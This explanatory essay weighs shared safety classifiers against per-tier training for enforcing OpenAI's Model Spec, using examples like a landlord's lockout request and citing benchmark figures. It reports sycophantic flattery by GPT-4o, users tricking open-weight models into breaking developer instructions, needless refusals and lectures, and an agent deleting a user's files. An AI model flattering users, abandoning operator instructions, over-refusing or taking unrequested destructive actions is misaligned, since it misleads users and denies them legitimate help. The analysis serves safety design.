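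One way to get a partial answer without retraining the tier is to have a second model rewrite the flagged text. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model as it writes, so that it still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests alternatives. This kind of steering usually changes the model's internal activations, so each tier would need its own version, just as it needs its own probe. Falling back to a model with good safe-completion training is simpler, but it helps only with flagged requests, and the landlord's harmless message shouldn't be flagged.

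### Tone, reasons and users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Models should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that have no basis. If a user writes that he hasn't slept for four days and that his neighbors are sending him messages through the radio, a good answer would recognize that he is frightened, avoid confirming that the messages exist, and encourage him to rest and to contact a doctor or someone he trusts.

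A classifier can block an answer that offers to decode the messages, but replacing it with a fixed refusal would leave a frightened person without help. The classifier might also learn to recognize a cold answer, but it couldn't write a warmer one.

Sending the conversation to a better-trained model works much better here. OpenAI used a router in ChatGPT to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. In October 2025 it updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, and reported that Instant now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations. ChatGPT then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without reasoning. A classifier can therefore give users of several models the same quality of care if it recognizes the distress and the developer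 has trained at least one model to respond well. A company that calls a small tier through an API would presumably have to build this routing itself.

Explaining a refusal is easier to standardize because the system can attach a message to each category, such as saying it doesn't help with entry to occupied homes. A landlord blocked under that category still wouldn't learn that a court order could change his position. A reasoning classifier could write him a specific explanation, though it wouldn't be fully reliable. In September 2025, OpenAI made safe completion the Model Spec's style for refusals, so simply blocking a request falls short of the company's published policy.

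Some of the tone can come from a shared system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality this way in January 2026. However, some tiers follow instructions more reliably than others. In one OpenAI test of its open-weight models, a developer message told the model never to output a certain phrase, and the user then tried to trick it into doing so. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the developer message 90.9% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b followed it 66.1% of the time. A text search on the output could enforce that instruction perfectly, but it could not check whether an answer is tactful.

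### Honesty, flattery and factual errors

If a flagship model says a village railway station opened in 1887 and the small tier says 1902, both answers may look equally confident, and a classifier can't tell which is wrong unless it has the correct date. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, OpenAI found that without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% of the questions incorrectly and gpt-oss-20b answered 91.4% incorrectly. This 13-point gap is wider than the gap between their rates of unsafe answers in any of the 11 categories of OpenAI's harder safety test. On PersonQA, which asks about people, the gap in wrong answers was only 4 points.

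The guard models based on these two have no more factual knowledge. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard answered 14.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and the smaller answered 7.2%. Checking a claim can be easier than recalling it, and a classifier with web search could look up the date. But it would then be a fact-checking system, which needs far more computing and takes far longer than assigning a safety label.

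Honesty is even harder for a classifier to enforce, because a false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so a mistake and a lie can have the same wording. An activation probe could in principle tell them apart, but each probe works on only one tier.

Flattery is similarly hard for a classifier to detect. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to the Model Spec. Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café that serves breakfast at night, and the model calls the idea brilliant. Whether that is flattery depends on what the model would have answered if the user had sounded doubtful. A tester can ask the question both ways, but a classifier in live traffic receives only one version. It could flag extravagant praise, but it would also flag deserved praise.

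With enough help, a language model can grade much more of a policy than its prohibitions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one prompt, the developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, whatever happens, and the user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times, using the full Model Spec and a short rubric that defines compliance for that prompt. The final score is the median. A deployed classifier would not have a rubric for each new customer question, and reading the full Model Spec five times would probably cost more than generating a small-tier model's answer.

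A developer could still run a check that takes less compute and have the model retry when its response fails. If a model complies 82% of the time and its failures are independent, one retry raises that to about 97%. But a model that has misunderstood an instruction will usually misunderstand it again, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Who is asking

A resident and a burglar can both write "I'm locked out of my flat", and a classifier has to give the two messages the same score. A trained model has the same limit because it reads the same text. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent. Through the API, it can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. But a classifier can only accept the claim or reject it, while a trained model can ask whether anybody else lives there, or give an answer that suits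 both people, such as advice to call a locksmith who will want proof of residence.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. If the system passes the account holder's age to the classifier, the classifier can apply stricter rules to teenagers and block violent or sexualized roleplay. But the principles also tell the model to offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult, and blocking a message does neither.

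An operator can also describe the setting in the classifier's policy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested guard models on CoSA, in which the setting changes what is acceptable. For example, a game may permit slurs, and a film or legal tool may permit graphic descriptions. The existing guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 0.755. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to reason before labeling reached 0.882, but only 0.837 when they limited its reasoning to one sentence. That limit did not lower its performance on ordinary safety tests. The short check that best fits a small tier's compute budget is therefore least adequate where the rules depend on context. Longer reasoning also does not verify that the operator described the setting truthfully.

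### Long conversations and agents

The landlord could spread his request over a week. He might ask which locks are common in old flats, how a pin lock works, what tools a locksmith carries and which locks take longest to open. Each exchange is acceptable alone, so a classifier that checks one exchange at a time should allow every answer.

Giving the classifier the whole conversation solves part of this. Reading 20 exchanges of 500 tokens once each means processing 10,000 tokens. Rereading the conversation from the start after every exchange means processing 105,000, although a classifier that stores its earlier calculations can avoid most of the repetition. Longer context doesn't help if the landlord opens a new chat for each question or uses several accounts. The model may also have less of the history than the classifier, because ChatGPT drops older parts of very long conversations. If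 a small tier can process less text than the flagship, it loses the earlier questions sooner and is less likely to detect the pattern.

Emotional reliance builds up even more slowly. Since October 2025, the Model Spec has included a "Respect real-world ties" section, which discourages language that could isolate users or make them depend on the assistant. Writing "I'm always here for you" every night for six months may be harmful, even if writing it once is kind. A separate classifier could read an account's history and flag growing dependence, if the developer keeps that history and the user accepts the monitoring. The developer would still have to train a model to write the next reply, which should be warm but also encourage the user to see other people.

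An agent can cause harm through actions that contain no forbidden text. OpenAI's example is a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. Deleting a file is a normal command, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the user meant. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles under which agents should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones.

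A classifier for agents' actions can enforce part of a policy by pausing each deletion or payment until the user confirms it. This works best for actions that are rare and easy to recognize. It works less well for an agent that sends 40 polite emails to find out one date, since no single email looks wrong. If every action needs confirmation, users will approve requests without reading them. A well-trained agent would need fewer interruptions because, before deleting anything, it would move the files into a folder from which the user could restore them.

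### Sorting the Model Spec

The table sorts the main provisions of the Model Spec by how much of each a shared classifier could enforce.

| Provision | Shared classifier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Can enforce | Withholding the answer satisfies the rule |
| No sexual content involving minors | Can enforce | Withholding the answer satisfies the rule |
| No meaningful help with other crimes | In part | It can block detailed instructions but can't write the permitted overview |
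| Protect people's privacy | In part | It can block personal data but can't tell who is entitled to it |
| Respond safely to self-harm, delusions and mania | In part | It can block a dangerous answer or choose another model |
| Extra protections for users under 18 | In part | It needs the user's age and can only enforce the prohibitions |
| Respect real-world ties | In part | It can flag a pattern if it has the account's history |
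| Limit an agent's scope and side effects | In part | It can pause recognizable, irreversible actions |
| Follow instructions in order of authority | In part | It can check fixed phrases and formats but can't settle most conflicts |
| Assume best intentions | Must be trained | A lecture or needless refusal contains nothing to block |
| Refuse with an explanation and alternatives | Must be trained | A label contains neither |
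| Be truthful and objective, and don't flatter | Must be trained | The text doesn't show the facts or what the model believes |
| Be clear about capabilities and limits | Must be trained | The limits differ from tier to tier |
| Do good work in a suitable style | Must be trained | Blocking poor work doesn't improve it |

The order of the rows doesn't follow the Model Spec's ranking. "Respect real-world ties" is a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override, yet a classifier can do little more than detect a problem. The first two rows also apply to only a tiny share of conversations, while style, honesty and the quality of the work matter in nearly all of them.

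### The case for training every tier

Blocking alone is enough for only two of the 14 rows. With or without a classifier, a developer has to train each tier to handle the other 12, or train one model and send the difficult requests to it. A developer that trains every tier already needs examples, graders and release tests for each one. Adding refusals to that training takes less work than setting up a separate program for them, which weakens the argument that a shared classifier is easier to administer.

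A developer can also use training to apply one policy across tiers. In OpenAI's method, one reward model scores each answer against the written policy for its category. If the developer uses the same reward model for the flagship and the small tier, both learn from the same judgments about occupied homes. They may not learn equally well, but the small tier has a chance to learn the flagship's answer to the landlord.

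Customers don't always choose their model tier. Since March 2026, OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Someone discussing a bereavement could therefore move to the smaller model mid-conversation. A shared classifier would enforce the same prohibitions on both models, but how caring the next answer is depends on how OpenAI trained the smaller one.

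The evidence that training makes models alike is modest. Guo and Wolfe report that GPT-5 Instant complied with the Model Spec on 82% of the test prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 84% and 87%. The gap fell from 7 points to 3, but with 596 prompts a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. Instant and Thinking models differ in how long they reason, and the later two also belong to different releases, so this isn't a clean comparison of sizes. The prompts are simple everyday scenarios rather than attacks, yet all four models, which were trained by the company that wrote the Model Spec, violated it on more than a tenth of them.

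That failure rate is the main weakness of the case for training. It is too high for the first two rows of the table, where a single answer can do great damage, and a classifier adds a second chance to catch what the model misses. OpenAI also warns that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec. In June 2025, it released a new version of o4-mini meant to improve answer length, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. A developer that relies on training still needs some kind of classifier to detect when training has gone wrong.
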